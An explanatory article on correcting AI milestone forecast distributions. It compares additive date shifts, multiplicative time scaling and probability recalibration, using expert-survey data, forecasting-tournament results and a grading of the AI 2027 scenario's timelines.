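# Correcting forecast distributions of AI milestone arrival dates

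## What an arrival-date forecast says and how it can be wrong

An arrival-date forecast gives probabilities for when something will first happen. In artificial intelligence, this is usually a milestone, a defined capability whose first achievement can be dated, such as an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad or a robot folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant. Researchers, experienced forecasters and members of the public make these forecasts in surveys and tournaments. If a group's past forecasts have erred in a consistent direction, a reader can try to correct the next one before relying on it. The stated distribution is the forecaster's original probabilities, and the corrected distribution is the result of applying a correction rule to them.

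Several such rules exist, and two of them can agree on the date by which arrival is 50% likely but differ widely on the chance of arrival within two years. The choice of rule matters now because many recent forecasts were too late. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, had put a 2.3% chance on the Olympiad gold that AI systems reached in July 2025. But not all forecasts erred in that direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which scored forecasts of test results rather than dates, found the median forecast nearly exact on two of five AI benchmarks and too optimistic on a third.

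### Reading the curve

A complete arrival-date forecast is a cumulative curve, F(t), which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t. The curve starts at zero and never falls. The date at which it reaches a given probability is called a quantile. For example, the 10% quantile is the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of having arrived, and the 50% quantile is the median. The early and late tails are the probabilities that the milestone arrives much sooner or much later than the median.

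AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers about dozens of milestones. For seven of them, the median answers were identical: a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. The seven include transcribing accented speech in a noisy room, composing a US Top 40 song, driving a truck, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. Each figure is a median across respondents, so perhaps no single researcher gave all three. Treating them as one forecaster's stated distribution does no harm here, and 5/10/20 will be the running example.

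Those figures are waiting times, counted in years from the day of the forecast. The researchers answered in May and June 2016, so as calendar dates the quantiles fall in mid-2021, mid-2026 and mid-2036. The two scales are easy to confuse, and they can give quite different impressions of how forecasts have changed. The same survey series also covers "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the median date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. The median waiting time fell from 45 years to 37, mostly because six years had passed.

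A forecast may include some probability that the milestone never arrives, or doesn't arrive before the last date in the question. This probability is called the never mass. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and if so, when. The median expert gave an 80% chance, which leaves a never mass of 20%, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming it happens, the panel's 25%, 50% and 75% dates were 2039, 2050 and 2065.

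The overall median is in the late 2050s, later than the conditional median of 2050. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This arithmetic treats medians from separate questions as one person's view, which is rough but good enough to show the size of the gap. Correcting the conditional dates without accounting for the other 20% leaves the forecast too early, for a reason unrelated to the forecasters' past errors.

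### Two ways of asking

Forecasters give only a few points on a probability curve, and the way they are asked affects their answers. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, uses two forms of question. Half the respondents receive fixed probabilities and supply years. The wording in the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire is "How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existing. The other half receive fixed years and supply the probability that HLMI exists in 10, 20 and 40 years.

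A consistent forecaster's answers to the two forms would be points on the same curve. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the forms logically equivalent but report that their respondents did not treat them that way. In 2016, the researchers who supplied years put the 50% point for HLMI 40 years away, while those who supplied probabilities gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years. The gap persisted in 2023, when the analysis by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put the fitted 50% point 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second, a doubling of the waiting time due to the wording.

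The seven milestones of the running example show that the effect is less regular than the HLMI figures suggest. All seven have the same answers in the first form, which imply 50% by year 10 and 90% by year 20. The median answers in the second form, also from AI Impacts, were these:

| Milestone | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | 65% | 95% | 99% |
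| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Rebuild a video scene from a new angle | 50% | 70% | 99% |
| Drive a truck | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Win a 5 km city race with a two-legged robot | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 27.5% | 50% | 90% |
| Infer the physical laws of a virtual world | 20% | 40% | 80% |

At 20 years, six of the seven figures are below the 90% that the first form implies, so they show the usual lateness. Speech transcription is above the implied figure at both 10 and 20 years. More strikingly, milestones that had identical forecasts when researchers supplied years range from 20% to 65% at year 10 when researchers supply probabilities. Respondents probably gave the round numbers 5, 10 and 20 whenever a task felt about a decade off. If so, the running example is a coarse summary of beliefs that differed a good deal between tasks.

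It is not known which form is more reliable. The 2017 paper found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature and averaged the two. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes the same lateness among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the effect is not limited to AI researchers. It also leaves open which answers are more reliable. A correction rule estimated from forecasts in one form may already contain the effect of that form, so applying it to forecasts in the other form could correct for the wording twice, or not at all.

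The two forms also differ in how they handle the probability that a milestone never arrives. A respondent who names a year for 90% limits that probability to at most 10%, even if unintentionally. Giving probabilities for a list of years sets no such limit beyond the last year's figure, and leaves open how the remainder divides between later arrival and no arrival. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports results from the 2022 tournament that covered the Olympiad question, which used both forms for different AI milestones. Asked for the date of an "advanced AI" that meets four test criteria, superforecasters gave 2035, 2060 and 2120 as their 5%, 50% and 95% points. Asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, they gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The remaining 25.2% covers both arrival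 after 2100 and no arrival, and the answers don't show how much belongs to each.

### Drawing a curve through three points

The analyst fills in everything between and beyond the points a respondent states. For the 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves. The gamma is a standard family for positive quantities such as waiting times. It has two adjustable parameters, so a curve that passes through two of the answers will usually miss the third.

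*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the 2023 responses to see where the fitted gamma distributions miss respondents' answers. When a gamma fitted poorly, it tended to match two of the three points and miss the other. In the worst fits, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% answer, never the median. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which reduces the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. In another case, the odds at the 10% point were off by a factor of 13.

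Part of the problem is how the fitting procedure scores errors. Least squares on probabilities treats fitting 94% to a stated 99% as no worse than fitting 45% to a stated 50%, although the first error multiplies the chance of a late arrival by six. Adamczewski recommends log loss, which penalises errors near 0 and 1 much more heavily, or better still a flexible curve that passes through all three points. He also found that these changes don't move the average over all respondents much, since most individual fits were acceptable. A reader who wants only the group's median date can therefore ignore the issue. It matters a great deal for correcting one forecaster's tails, because a correction applied to a badly fitted curve adjusts probabilities that the forecaster never stated.

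The running example happens to suit another two-parameter family, the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The three answers double at each step, from 5 to 10 to 20, so in log time the 10% and 90% points sit at equal distances from the median. The 90% point of a bell curve lies 1.2816 standard deviations above its centre, and the log standard deviation must therefore be ln 2 / 1.2816 = 0.541. With Φ for the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve,

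F(t) = Φ( ln(t/10) / 0.541 ).

This passes through all three points exactly. For matching the best human entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, however, the 2016 medians were 15, 35 and 55 years. No lognormal can pass through all three, because they are evenly spaced in years and not in ratios.

Even for 5/10/20, the choice of family changes the probabilities away from the stated points. A gamma curve with shape parameter 3 and median 10 also reaches 90% at year 20, but it gives 15% by year 5, where the forecaster said 10%. By year 2 it gives 1.7%, while the lognormal gives 0.15%. The choice of family, which most readers of a survey never see, therefore changes the chance of very early arrival tenfold.

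The formula also shows how to update an old forecast in a later year. Suppose five years pass and the milestone has not arrived. The 10% probability of arrival within those five years drops to zero, the remaining probabilities scale up by 1/0.9, and the median moves from 10 to 10.7 years after the original forecast. This routine update should come before any judgement that the forecaster was biased.

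### Centre, spread and tail

A stated distribution can be wrong in its centre, its spread, or the shape of one tail, and correcting one of these errors can make another worse.

A forecast's centre can be wrong even when its spread is proportionally right. If milestones with stated quantiles of 5, 10 and 20 years actually follow a curve with quantiles of 3, 6 and 12 years, the stated dates are too late, and about 83% of such milestones arrive before the stated median.

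A forecast with the wrong spread might have the correct median of 10 years while the true 10% and 90% points are 2.5 and 40 years. About 26% of milestones then arrive before year 5 and another 26% after year 20, though the forecaster gave each a 10% chance. Moving every date earlier would fix the early surprises but add to the late ones.

A forecast can also be wrong in only one tail. The forecaster may be right about the median and later dates but underestimate the chance of a quick breakthrough. For example, they may expect a tenth of such milestones to arrive within 5 years when a quarter do. Moving the median earlier or widening the curve on both sides doesn't correct this error.

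To tell these faults apart one needs a common scale for milestones with very different waiting times. The PIT value, short for probability integral transform, provides it: it is the stated probability of arrival by the date on which the milestone in fact arrived. If a milestone with the running example's distribution arrives after six years, its PIT value is

F(6) = Φ( ln 0.6 / 0.541 ) = Φ(−0.944) = 0.17.

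The forecaster had given a 17% chance of arrival by that date, so the PIT (probability integral transform) value is 0.17. Over many milestones, a well-calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, since a tenth of arrivals should come before the 10% quantile and half before the median. If the forecasts are centred too late, the values cluster near 0. If they are too narrow, the values cluster near both ends, and if they are too wide, in the middle. If they give too little probability to very early arrivals, too many values fall below about 0.1, while those in the upper half of the range stay evenly spread.

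For the Olympiad forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute reported 2.3% from superforecasters and 8.6% from experts in the field. Read as probabilities of gold by 2025, these are PIT values of about 0.02 and 0.09. Both are low, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster also gets a value below 0.1 one time in ten, and a single low value fits all three faults equally well. Only a collection of milestones can separate the faults, and even those milestones are not independent draws, because one good year for the field can bring many of them forward together.

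The collection should also include milestones that have not arrived. The 2016 researchers gave 2, 4 and 6 years as their 10%, 50% and 90% points for AI beating the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds. That had still not happened when Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the survey, after the 90% date had passed. Such a milestone is right-censored, meaning that we know only a lower bound on its waiting time, so we know only that its PIT value exceeds 0.9. Leaving out milestones with no arrival date would bias the collection toward forecasts that were too late, because it would remove those that were too early.

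### Moving dates or remapping probabilities

Correction rules fall into two families, one of which moves dates. If F(t) is the stated probability of arrival within t years, the corrected probability is G(t) = F(h(t)), where h(t) is the waiting time at which to read the stated curve. Subtracting four years from every date corresponds to h(t) = t + 4. Multiplying every waiting time by 0.6 corresponds to h(t) = t/0.6, so the corrected probability of arrival within 6 years is the stated probability of arrival within 10.

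The other family of corrections keeps the dates and changes the probabilities attached to them. The corrected forecast is G(t) = R(F(t)), where R is a recalibration map that replaces each stated cumulative probability with a corrected one, usually based on past PIT values. If half of past milestones arrived by the time their stated cumulative probability had reached 17%, R turns 0.17 into 0.50.

All three rules move the median in the running example from 10 years to 6. For a single forecast, the distinction between them is partly a matter of notation, because any continuous curve that keeps rising allows a change of dates to be rewritten as a change of probabilities, and vice versa. The two families give different results when the same rule is applied to a different forecast. For example, a very confident forecaster might state 9, 10 and 11 years as the 10%, 50% and 90% points. Multiplying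 these dates by 0.6 puts the median at 6 years, which this forecaster had all but ruled out. The recalibration map puts it at the stated 17% quantile, about 9.3 years. A recalibration map changes dates most where the forecaster was least sure, whereas rules that move dates by a fixed amount or factor ignore how sure the forecaster was.

The two corrections also treat the probability that the milestone never arrives differently. If a stated curve levels off at 80% because the forecaster thinks the milestone may be impossible, multiplying the waiting times cannot raise it above 80%, whereas a recalibration map R replaces 0.8 with R(0.8). If the missing 20% includes arrivals after the last date in the question, multiplying the waiting times can also require probabilities that the forecaster was never asked for. For example, scaling the 2026 panel's waiting times by 0.6 makes the corrected probability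 for 2100 equal to the stated probability for about 2149, but the panel's questions stopped at 2100.

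## Moving every date earlier by a fixed number of years

The simplest way to correct forecasts that run late is to subtract the same number of years from every date. If past forecasts put milestones about three years too late, an analyst moves every quantile of the next forecast three years earlier. This is the additive shift. With d for the number of years, the corrected distribution is

G(t) = F(t + d),

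so the corrected probability of arrival within t years is the stated probability of arrival within t + d years.

With d = 3, the running example's quantiles of 5, 10 and 20 years become 2, 7 and 17. The 10% and 90% points are still 15 years apart, because every date moves by the same amount. But the curve gets wider in proportion to the wait, with the 90% point rising from 4 times the 10% point to 8.5 times. Early dates change proportionally more, since three years is 60% of the wait to the 10% point but only 15% of the wait to the 90% point.

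Moving every date earlier doesn't change the probability that the milestone never arrives. After a three-year shift, a curve that levels off at 80% still levels off at 80%, but three years sooner. Some respondents to the 2023 researcher survey wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked for a year. Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000 years for them, and subtracting three from that number has no practical effect. The shift also works when a question has a last date. The 2026 expert panel's corrected probability for 2100 is its uncorrected probability for 2103, which requires only a short extrapolation.

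### Probability in the past

The main defect of the shift is that the corrected curve no longer starts at zero. On the day of the forecast it has already reached F(d), the probability that the forecaster gave to arrival within the first d years. In the running example this is

G(0) = F(3) = Φ( ln 0.3 / 0.541 ) = Φ(−2.23) = 0.013.

So 1.3% of the probability falls before the date of the forecast, which hardly matters. For short forecasts the share can be much larger. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 1, 3 and 5.5 years as their 10%, 50% and 90% points for an AI that plays poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Subtracting three years gives −2, 0 and 2.5, which puts half of the distribution in the past. Grace and colleagues report a fitted median of 3.6 years for this milestone, based on 37 respondents and both forms of the question, so on that curve the share is a little under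 half. The poker forecast didn't need correcting, because the poker program Pluribus beat a group of professionals that included a World Series champion in 2019, and the judges who graded the milestones for Asterisk agreed that this counted.

An analyst can deal with the misplaced probability by deleting it and scaling up the rest:

G(t) = ( F(t + d) − F(d) ) / ( 1 − F(d) ).

The median in the running example then moves from 7 to 7.1 years. The poker median moves from today to between 1.1 and 1.6 years away, depending on how one draws the curve between the stated points. The same formula updates an old forecast after d years without an arrival. The analyst is therefore treating today's forecast as if it were d years old, which is reasonable when the milestone definitely hasn't arrived.

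Deleting and rescaling has two side effects. It raises the never mass, so if a tenth of the probability is deleted, a never mass of 20% becomes 22%. It also weakens the correction and can even cancel it. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone the same chance of arriving each year, provided it has not already arrived. Cutting off the first d years and rescaling then returns the stated distribution for any d. The effect is weaker in the running example, but even there no value of d can bring the median below about 4.2 years.

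Another repair keeps the probability that the shift moved into the past and assigns all of it to the day of the forecast. Quantiles still in the future stay where the shift put them, so the median is 7 years away in the running example and today for poker. Taken literally, this gives the poker milestone a 50% chance of arriving on the day of the forecast. Once that day passes without an arrival, the routine update removes that probability and leaves the rescaled curve, to within a day.

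The third option is to treat the forecast as being about when a task becomes feasible rather than when it is first demonstrated. The researcher surveys ask about feasibility, which they define as within reach of a well-resourced laboratory in under a year, whether or not any laboratory wants to try. A task can be feasible for some time before anyone demonstrates it, so it makes sense to assign probability to past dates, such as a 50% chance that winning at poker was already feasible in mid-2016. Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 milestones, similarly says his count of achieved tasks is probably conservative because laboratories may not have disclosed everything they could do. This reading doesn't help with a milestone that requires a public event, such as a gold medal at the Olympiad.

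| Treatment of probability in the past | Median, running example | Median, 2016 poker forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it and rescale | 7.1 years | 1.1 to 1.6 years |
| Pile it on the day of the forecast | 7 years | Today |
| Read it as "already feasible" | Feasible in 7 years, demonstrated up to a year later | Feasible today, demonstrated within a year if a laboratory starts now |

The choice makes almost no difference in the running example, but for poker it determines whether the corrected forecast still includes any waiting time.

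### Forecasters who are behind the news

A fixed shift is the right correction if forecasters' knowledge is out of date by a constant amount. Suppose a researcher's knowledge of the field is L years old but otherwise sound. Their stated distribution of waiting times would have been correct L years ago, so every quantile of the wait from today should be L years shorter, and the shift d should equal L.

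If forecasts are always L years too late, the gap between the predicted year and the actual year should be about the same for every milestone. Predicted dates should also stay the same from one survey to the next, because the true date is fixed and the forecast is always L years after it.

The 2022 researcher survey tests the first prediction unusually directly, because it repeated the tasks from 2016 whether or not Grace and colleagues thought AI had already done them. If respondents didn't know about recent achievements, they should have put those tasks in the future, and they did, although a few answered zero. According to Asterisk, the median respondent expected the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. The median answer was 2025 for sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes and for writing simple Python code, two tasks that the judges considered achieved in 2021.

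Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done, and so rejected the right answer. Five other tasks avoid this problem because no AI could do them at the time of the survey, but ChatGPT could about three months later. The median forecasts for those five were 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years, so the gaps between forecast and arrival are about as large as for the tasks already achieved.

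Five of the eight gaps are between roughly four and five years, and the other three are between eight and ten. They are more regular than one might expect, but no single constant fits them all. The longer gaps are also hard to believe as literal lags. An eight-year lag on poker would mean that the 2022 respondents knew the field as it stood in 2014, yet the researchers surveyed in 2016 had named the correct year. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, but the surveyors chose both groups in the same way.

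The Python task shows how much these gaps depend on grading. The question specified a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, and it is debatable whether a language model trained on large amounts of public code qualifies. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers non-profit, dates the achievement to 2023 or 2024. It also puts the 2022 forecast at about 2027, probably because it uses the fitted curves rather than the median answers. The two differences nearly cancel, so the gap is three or four years instead of four.

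The second prediction, that a constant lag would leave predicted dates unchanged between surveys, fits the data less well. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later. Asterisk compares this with Platt's Law, the observation that people always seem to place human-level AI about thirty years ahead. If respondents had given the same waiting time in both surveys, predicted dates would have moved six years later, so the result is halfway between a constant lag and a constant waiting time. Disappointing progress on some tasks could also explain part of the shift. In 2023, after ChatGPT, the predicted date for simple Python code moved about two years earlier within a single year, according to figures from 80,000 Hours, so any lag varies over time.

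Habit would be a worse problem than a lag, because moving every date earlier cannot correct it. Asterisk reports a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve tasks and the order in which it achieved them. Subtracting a constant from every date cannot improve that correlation, because it leaves the predicted order unchanged.

### An outdated revenue figure

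We can only guess how old each respondent's information was. But one question in the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 gave respondents outdated information. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and gave $4.7 billion as the current figure. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. According to Epoch AI, the true total was around $6.4 billion by the end of 2024.

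The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion. The median forecast was about 3.4 times the outdated figure respondents were shown, and applying that ratio to the correct figure gives $21.8 billion. By these estimates, the outdated figure accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of the shortfall. Most of the rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, faster than respondents expected.

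The two mistakes look quite different once they are expressed as delays. At threefold growth, starting from $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion delays the forecast date for any revenue level by the same amount, a little over three months:

ln(6.4 / 4.7) / ln 3 = 0.28 years.

An additive shift corrects this constant error. But expecting threefold growth when the true rate is 4.8-fold produces an error that increases over time. A forecaster with the correct starting figure would have expected revenue to reach $30.4 billion about five months later than it did. If growth had continued at the same pace, the forecast for a level ten times higher would have been about a year late, so no single value of d corrects both dates.

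Outdated information doesn't always make the final forecast late. The same survey initially showed an outdated top score for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, yet the median forecast was too high. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median was about 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Forecasters then overreacted to the announcement, and the median rose to about 10% above the result.

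### Errors that grow with the wait

The growth-rate mistake points to a general objection to a fixed shift. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their distant dates much more than their near ones, whereas forecasters who were merely a few years behind would have moved both by the same amount. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date moved one year earlier on average for the 32 tasks that both surveys covered, 13 years earlier for HLMI, and 48 years earlier for the automation of all occupations.

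Differences between the questions might explain some of this, but the pattern also appears within a single forecast:

| | 10% date, 2022 → 2023 | 50% date, 2022 → 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2029 → 2027 | 2060 → 2047 |
| Automation of all occupations | 2050 → 2037 | 2164 → 2116 |

An additive shift would have moved the 10% date and the median by the same number of years. For HLMI, the median moved more than six times as far. The two changes are much closer as proportions of the wait, which fell from 7 years to 4 at the 10% point and from 37 to 24 at the median. Nobody knows yet when HLMI will arrive, and the 2023 dates may also be wrong, so these revisions can't be treated as forecast errors. But they show that researchers did not respond to a year of surprising news by subtracting a constant from their dates.

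The shift can be defended as a correction for short forecasts, not for forecasts of 40 or 140 years. If an error has a constant part and a part that grows with the wait, the constant part is larger when the wait is short. In the revenue example, the outdated figure matters more than the wrong growth rate only for levels less than about eight months away. The 2022 survey answers suggest a lag of four or five years, which could outweigh the growing part for a decade or so.

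The reply is sound but incomplete. The shift puts the most probability in the past when forecasts are short, so the choice of repair matters most for them. The evidence for a lag of four or five years is also selective, because it comes only from tasks that AI had already done or was about to do. In 2022 the median respondent also put folding laundry and assembling any Lego set five years away. Subtracting four and a half years would have placed both within about six months, but neither had happened when Asterisk graded the list in 2023. The shift is better justified when an analyst can date the forecaster's information directly, as with the August revenue figure, than when the analyst has to infer d from the milestones that happened to arrive early.

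## Multiplying the waiting time: correction in log time

A forecaster who expects AI companies' revenue to triple each year, when it grows 4.8-fold, overestimates the wait for every future revenue level by the same factor, ln 4.8 / ln 3 = 1.43. Multiplying each waiting time by the inverse, 0.70, corrects the forecast. A 17-month wait becomes about one year, and a 3.5-year wait becomes about 2.5 years.

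This is time scaling. With c for the factor, the corrected distribution is

G(t) = F(t/c),

so the corrected probability of arrival within t years is the stated probability of arrival within t/c years. A factor below 1 moves dates earlier and a factor above 1 moves them later. With c = 0.7, the running example's quantiles of 5, 10 and 20 years become 3.5, 7 and 14. The three-year shift gave the same median but put the other two quantiles at 2 and 17. Scaling takes only a year and a half off the 10% date and six years off the 90% date.

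Scaling also avoids the main defect of the shift, which can put probability before the day of the forecast. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so the corrected curve starts where the stated one did. A three-year shift pushed half of the 2016 poker forecast of 1, 3 and 5.5 years into the past. Scaling changes that forecast to 0.7, 2.1 and 3.9 years, which needs no repair.

### The same distance for every quantile

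In log time, scaling is itself a shift. Because ln(cT) = ln T + ln c, a factor of 0.7 moves every quantile by ln 0.7 = −0.357, whether the wait is five years or fifty. The running example's corrected curve is

G(t) = Φ( ln(t/7) / 0.541 ),

which differs from the stated curve only in its median. In years the distribution gets narrower, since the gap between the 10% and 90% dates falls from 15 years to 10.5. In log time the spread stays at 0.541, and the 90% date is still four times as far away as the 10% date. Scaling therefore assumes that the forecaster's uncertainty was right in proportion to the wait. It does nothing for a forecaster whose median is correct but whose range is too narrow.

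Statisticians know this rule as the accelerated failure time model. It comes from survival analysis, the study of how long it takes until an event such as a death or a machine breakdown. The model is usually written

log T = Xβ + ε,

where X describes the case (for example, whether a patient received a drug), β is the size of the effect and ε is random variation. A drug with effect β multiplies every quantile of the survival time by exp(β). As *Characterizing quantile-varying covariate effects under the accelerated failure time model* (2023) points out, the multiplier is the same at every quantile and doesn't depend on the shape of the original curve. In an AI forecast, the stated distribution takes the place of the untreated patients, and ln c takes the place of β.

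The term "acceleration factor" is easy to misread because some papers apply it to speed and others to duration. *Bayesian Survival Analysis Using the rstanarm R Package* (2020) applies it to speed, so a factor of 0.5 means approaching the event at half speed, which doubles the survival time. *Group lasso priors for Bayesian accelerated failure time models* (2024) applies it to the survival time itself, so a factor of 0.5 would halve that time. Here, the factor c multiplies the time, so the pace of progress, which multiplies the speed, is 1/c.

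Multiplying the waiting times by a single factor comes close to reproducing the revisions that researchers made between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which no single shift could match. The wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), measured from 2023, fell to 0.67 of its earlier length at the 10% date and 0.65 at the median. For the automation of all occupations, the factors were 0.52 and 0.66. A factor of two thirds therefore reproduces three of the four changes almost exactly, although these are changes in researchers' opinions rather than measured forecast errors.

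### Estimating the factor

An analyst with a record of past forecasts can compute an error ratio for each milestone, the actual waiting time divided by the stated median. Averaging these ratios gives the wrong value of c, because the direction of the correction can depend on which time is divided by which. Suppose two milestones both had stated medians of 10 years, and one arrived after 5 years and the other after 20. The error ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, so the analyst would make every forecast a quarter longer. If the analyst divides stated by actual times instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the mean is again 1.25, so the analyst would conclude that the forecasts were too long.

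Averaging the logarithms removes the contradiction. The two log ratios are −0.693 and 0.693, so their mean is zero and c is 1, whichever way round the analyst divides. In general,

ln c = mean of ln(error ratio).

This follows from the model, in which *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) defines an effect as a difference in average log time. The plain mean of the error ratios is biased even in a large sample. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster always gave distributions shaped like the running example, the ratios would average 1.16, because a few long waits outweigh many short ones. An analyst using that mean would lengthen forecasts that needed no correction.

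The log average can also give the wrong correction when the stated distribution is skewed in log time. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a milestone the same chance of arriving each year, provided it has not already arrived. The mean log error ratio then implies c = 0.81, which cuts the waiting time by almost a fifth when no correction is needed. The analyst can avoid this by comparing each log waiting time with the mean log waiting time under the forecaster's distribution, instead of with the log of the median. For a lognormal such as the running example, the two are the same.

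The correction also has to account for milestones that haven't arrived. According to *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017), the accelerated failure time model differs from ordinary regression on log time only in including such right-censored cases. The likelihood uses the probability density at the arrival date for each milestone that has arrived, and the probability of a wait at least as long as the one so far for each that hasn't.

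Consider three milestones with the running example's distribution. Two arrived after 5 and 7 years, and the third has not arrived after 12.

| Treatment of the third milestone | Estimate of c |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.59 |
| Pretend it arrived today | 0.75 |
| Count it as a wait of more than 12 years | 0.83 |

Leaving out the unfinished case makes the correction more than twice as large as it should be. Analysts can easily make this mistake with records of AI forecasts, because only milestones that have arrived have a date and an account of how they happened.

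The tasks that ChatGPT could do about three months after the 2022 survey show how far the estimate can go wrong. Their median forecasts ranged from 4 to 10 years, so the mean log error ratio gives c = 0.04. Multiplying by that factor would shorten a 10-year median to about five months, and the same survey's 37-year median for HLMI to a year and a half. The factor isn't credible, because the tasks are a selection of quick arrivals. It is also too sensitive to small differences in arrival time. If ChatGPT had come six weeks after the survey instead of three months, c would be half as large, although the difference is trivial next to forecasts of several years. The log error ratio is undefined for the three tasks that AI had already done when the survey took place.

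Short waits are therefore a problem for scaling as well as for the shift. Scaling handles a short forecast well, but a very short actual wait can dominate the estimate of c. An analyst can reduce this effect by using the median of the log error ratios or by setting a minimum wait of, say, six months. Another option is to test scaled forecasts directly against outcomes, as Levermore did. With any of these methods, a small record leaves c uncertain, which is a reason to widen the corrected distribution.

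### The pace multiplier for AI 2027

The best-known use of time scaling in AI forecasting moves forecast dates later. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's many numerical predictions about test scores, revenue and computing power with what happened. They expressed the result as a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means progress is on the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

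OpenAI's valuation illustrates the measure. In the scenario, leading companies reached valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, after about six and a half months. Simply dividing the predicted wait by the actual wait gives a pace of roughly 0.4. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

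Combining such figures requires a choice of weights. The fifteen individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought computing power mattered less to the pace of AI progress than its share of the predictions would suggest. They therefore averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%, and reported a headline figure of roughly 65%. Their reason is sensible, but the choice of average matters because it multiplies the scenario's waiting times by between 1.2 (at 84%) and 1.7 (at 58%).

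The measured pace of progress also depends on the baseline. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. This length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's own model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

To restate the scenario's dates, one keeps April 2025 fixed and divides each waiting time by the pace. For the start of 2027 and a pace of 65%, this gives

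2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.65 = 2027.9.

In the same way, the end of 2027 becomes mid-2029, so the scenario's one-year takeoff lasts about a year and a half. It runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, as in the February grading. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow down. They allowed for this in a separate model, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A single factor cannot make this adjustment, because using one means assuming that the pace so far will continue.

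As more data came in, the estimate rose. A note that Lifland and Kokotajlo added in July put the pace at about 75%, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. The same calculation gives these dates:

| Pace | Factor c | Coding automated (scenario: start of 2027) | Superintelligence (scenario: end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.67 | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
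| 65% | 1.54 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | 1.33 | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 |
| 90% | 1.11 | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Part of the rise may come from a change in what the group counted. In August it dropped the older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025. One of the scenario's clearest overestimates was among them: it predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best actual score was 74.5%. Dropping expired predictions is defensible for measuring the current pace, but harder to defend for estimating c, which should cover the whole period since publication.

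Pace is least suited to describing the measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. This measure was far behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up that already existed in early 2025. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the pace framing less natural. An additive shift corrects a wrong starting point, but converting that error into a slower pace projects it onto every later date.

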